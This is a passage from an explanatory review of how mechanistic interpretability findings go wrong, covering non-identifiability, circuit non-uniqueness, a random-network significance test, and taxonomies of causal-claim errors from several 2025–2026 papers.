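- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly.
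- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measure and claim.** Researchers measure one thing and claim another, for instance when they report that a network computes a concept because a probe can decode it.

To make these precise, the paper treats an explanation e as something that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be without a certain head. Its risk is its average error over the questions q that researchers care about:

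L(e) = average over q of D(true answer to q, answer from e)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. Even the lowest possible L is high under misspecification. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations share the lowest L. More data reduces estimation error but does not distinguish between these explanations. To do that, researchers have to ask new kinds of question or allow fewer kinds of explanation.

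The proposed statistical test deals with results that require no learning. Researchers run the same analysis on B copies of the network with random weights and count the copies, k, that score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

The added 1s count the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to land at any rank. With 20 random copies there are 21 networks, so its chance of ranking first would be 1/21, or about 0.048. Twenty copies can therefore give a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only if none of them matches the trained network's score. If one does, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

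The paper applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random copies each. For sentiment, probes did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not differ significantly from probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. The random copies for this task kept the trained word vectors, which alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates. Passing the vectors through random layers lowered this to 38 percent, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random layers.

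BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. The probes used 1,000 sentences and averaged the activations in each, and a larger sample or a finer measure might have revealed a difference. Passing the test also proves little, since a misleading result can depend on something the network learned. The paper calls the test a low bar.

What researchers randomize also matters. In Eftekharizadeh's study, shuffling the labels exposed a problem that random directions had missed, because shuffling tests whether the fitting procedure alone would produce the effect.

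### Is non-identifiability the root cause?

*Dead Salmons* describes non-identifiability as the most fundamental of the four failures and the shared cause of the field's problems. It arises in probing and dictionary learning mainly because many models fit the same activations, which the paper calls underspecification, and in patching and ablation mainly because of overdetermination, where a network has several pathways that are each sufficient.

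The paper gives a minimal example of overdetermination. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher tests each possible circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, which simplicity can't break because the nodes are interchangeable. But the researcher can also set one node to 1 while X is 0, and compare the output with what each circuit predicts.

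| | Output after setting A to 1 | Output after setting B to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes is right each time. It is easy to see which interventions to try in a network this small, but much harder in a large one.

Much of the evidence for the root-cause claim comes from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). The team studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The team ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron so that the gates matched the activations.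 They found an average of 535.8 such assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms: "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They searched for neurons that responded to patching exactly as an algorithm predicted. They found such neurons for both algorithms, with 159 different matches in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of gate assignments rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect fits for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. In a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

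The counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. In one XOR network in the paper's appendix, only four of 56 candidate formulas passed, and all four are versions of "A or B, but not both", with labels swapped or a step repeated. Some of the rival locations exist because two neurons do the same job. The number of explanations also fell as networks had to learn more gates at once, up to about four. Language models, which learn many tasks, might therefore have fewer explanations too. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to larger models, but say that somebody would have to show why.

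Language models have some of this ambiguity. In a demonstration by Goodfire, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", who is an intermediate step in the reasoning. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires, using three smaller models and about ten two-step questions for each. For every question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets, setting the neurons in each subset to their activations from the first step of the question (for example, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

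The full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, and random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each had the same effect alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the results, so the difference needs to be tested again.

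*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" for two circuits that both reproduce a model's performance but share few connections. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, half of all pairs of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections or less. The circuits were also functionally unrelated, with an agreement of 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Low overlap might be harmless if the circuits did the same thing, as in the cases reviewed in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), where models run several interchangeable pathways at once.

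If a model really has two working pathways, evidence for either one is sound, and the only mistake is to claim that pathway is the sole mechanism. Méloux and colleagues accept that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. They think this resolves Makelov and colleagues' dispute with Wu and colleagues, because patching a learned subspace can be useful even if it activates a dormant pathway. That resolves the disagreement about usefulness but leaves open what the model does in normal runs.

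The root-cause claim is also nearly true by definition. When evidence would look much the same if a claim were false, some rival explanation must fit that evidence about as well. The root-cause claim describes nearly every case in the table well, but it does little to help a researcher decide whether to change the sentences, the patch or the probe. It also fits the original salmon result poorly, because that was an estimation error that a routine correction removes.

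### Two other ways to sort the errors

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors using Pearl's ladder of causation. Suppose a model refuses some harmful requests. Finding activations that predict refusal is evidence of an association, while finding that changing them produces more refusals is evidence about an intervention. A claim that the model would have refused one particular request if one activation had been different is counterfactual, and needs stronger evidence still. Joshi and colleagues call it a rung mismatch when a claim is higher on the ladder than its evidence, and an identification gap when evidence of the right kind still fits several answers. *What's your Use Case?* proposed an earlier taxonomy based on the same hierarchy.

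In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used language models to grade 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5 percent of the claims with a valid grade, the wording could imply a higher rung than the method supports. Excluding claims that rest only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowers the figure to 47 percent. The figure was 41.9 percent when the main grading model, Claude Opus 4.5, regraded the claims with a fixed prompt. The grading also placed "encodes" on the top rung, although many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can recover the information. Joshi and colleagues warn that the study measures loose wording and is not evidence that the findings are unreliable.

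*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) sorts errors by the assumption that failed. For example, researchers who patch a component assume that they are not activating a dormant pathway, and those who interpret a dictionary assume that its entries are the network's own units. Lin and Liu want researchers who make causal claims to list such assumptions, test at least one, and say how their conclusions would change if it were false. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where researchers routinely state the assumptions behind a causal claim.

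The audit first covered ten papers selected by hand. None had a section on its identification assumptions or tried to falsify one, though six discussed them in part. Eight relied at least partly on a score, such as faithfulness, where they needed to state an assumption. In a second sample of 30 papers, two coders also found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of those papers substituted a score for a stated assumption, depending on how the audit resolved the coders' disagreements.

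The second audit is much weaker than it looks because its coders read only abstracts and details such as title and venue. A section in the body of a paper would not appear there, so they would probably have counted zero even if every paper had one. The first audit covered the main text, but it had only one coder and a small sample.

These schemes correspond only roughly to the five sources of error.

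| Source | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Joshi and colleagues | Lin and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Estimation error, or non-identifiability if the rival explanations differ only on new inputs | Local effect described as general | No matching assumption |
| Intervention | Non-identifiability, through overdetermination | Identification gap | The patch activates no parallel pathway |
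| Fitted surrogate model | Non-identifiability, through underspecification, or misspecification | Identification gap | The dictionary recovers the network's own units; the search finds genuine alignments |
| Metric | Mismatch between measure and claim | Either kind of gap | The score reflects the property of interest |
| Human inference | Mismatch between measure and claim | Rung mismatch | A score takes the place of an assumption |

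Several of the best-documented illusions begin with the choice of inputs, but none of the assumptions that Lin and Liu list concerns that choice. They offer their lists as examples, so others could add an assumption about inputs. But their proposal exempts non-causal claims, so "this neuron responds to song titles" would still need no disclosure.

### Two hard cases

Yavuz also ran a simpler experiment, in which Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27 percent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on ten new questions. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations hardly vary. They typically differed from their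 average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model relies on the neurons' steady output, but there is no sign that they carry information about a particular capital, although the zeroing results alone could easily suggest that they do.

By the rule for the five sources, the error lies in the intervention, because the finding disappears when the researcher swaps activations instead of setting them to zero. This verdict depends on the claim, since the evidence is sound if the claim is only that the model relies on these neurons. The other schemes do less well:

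- A comparison with random networks would probably miss the error, because a random network has no real preference for the right answer to disrupt.
- On Pearl's ladder, "these neurons encode the capital" is a rung too high for the evidence. But what exposed the error was another intervention, on the same rung as the first.
- Lin and Liu do list the relevant assumption, that a change in behaviour reflects the content under study. They list it under probing, though, and not under patching.

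The non-linear alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues trained worked on new data even when the network was random, so the usual check for overfitting did not catch the error. Comparing the trained network with random networks works well here, because p is 1 if every random copy scores as high as the trained network.

This case also suits the root-cause argument, since almost any algorithm fits almost any network. Under the rule for the five sources, the error comes mainly from the fitted map. It would be an identification gap in Joshi and colleagues' scheme, and a search that found a spurious alignment in Lin and Liu's. These descriptions are compatible, but none of them determines how flexible the map should be. Sutter and colleagues think researchers must decide case by case. They suggest linear maps where there is reason to believe the network represents the features linearly, and otherwise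 a compromise between the map's accuracy and complexity.

### Would better methods be enough?

*Dead Salmons* also considers the view that the failures are separate faults, which better methods will fix one at a time. This view has considerable support, because researchers have addressed several faults without a general theory of what goes wrong. Makelov and colleagues avoided their illusion by searching in the residual stream instead of an MLP layer. Huang and colleagues made rare dictionary features more robust to paraphrase with one extra training term. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers stability guarantees for circuits, which can otherwise change substantially when a few examples are replaced with equivalent ones.

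The paper replies that many successful fixes, such as limits on a probe's capacity and random baselines, are ordinary statistical remedies that researchers rediscover for each method. Labeling them that way would make them easier to apply across methods. This point about practice is reasonable even if the failures have no single cause.

Fixes for one error have often introduced another. Researchers turned to interventions because probes and top-activating examples could not show what a network uses, but then found that some patches work through pathways the network does not normally use. They learned subspaces because single neurons seemed too restrictive, but more flexible maps then fitted even random networks. A stable method can also mislead, because it can make the same mistake every time.
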